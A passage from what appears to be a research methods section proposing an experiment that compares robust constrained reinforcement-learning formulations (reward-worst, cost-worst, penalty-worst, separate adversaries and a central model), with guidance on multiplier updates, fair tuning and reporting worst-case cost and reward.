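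The random problems with five plausible models would suit the full comparison, starting with one constraint. For each policy, one can calculate the reward and cost under all five models, so every adversary can choose its model exactly. This removes the effect that made Bossens's two penalty-worst versions so different. The experiment would compare five versions: reward-worst, cost-worst, penalty-worst, separate, and one that trains on a single central model. All five would start from the same policies, use the same update rule, and get the same amount of tuning.

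Each formulation's multiplier has to respond to the cost under the model that the formulation prescribes. If the reward-worst version raised its multiplier in response to the worst-case cost, the experiment would no longer test the reward-worst rule. If the algorithm learns from simulated runs, separate adversaries need two sets of runs per update, so the comparison should report results both for equal numbers of updates and for equal numbers of simulated steps.

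The experiment should report the largest cost and the lowest reward over all five models as separate main results, along with the share of training runs that end with a safe policy. A penalised score could supplement these numbers but not replace them. Because multiplier methods can switch back and forth between policies, the experiment should evaluate both the last policy and a random draw from all the policies found.

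The problems should also vary in how strongly the two worst cases conflict. If the same model is worst for both reward and cost under every policy, all the versions except the one with the central model have the same optimum, so any remaining differences between those four come from the optimisation. One can then change the costs step by step until the model with the lowest reward also has the lowest cost, as with the machine's wear. If the choice of adversary matters in practice, the differences should grow as the costs change, with the reward-worst version exceeding the budget by increasing amounts. Later experiments could use rectangular sets, where robust dynamic programming can still compute each policy's worst-case reward and cost, and then problems with several constraints.
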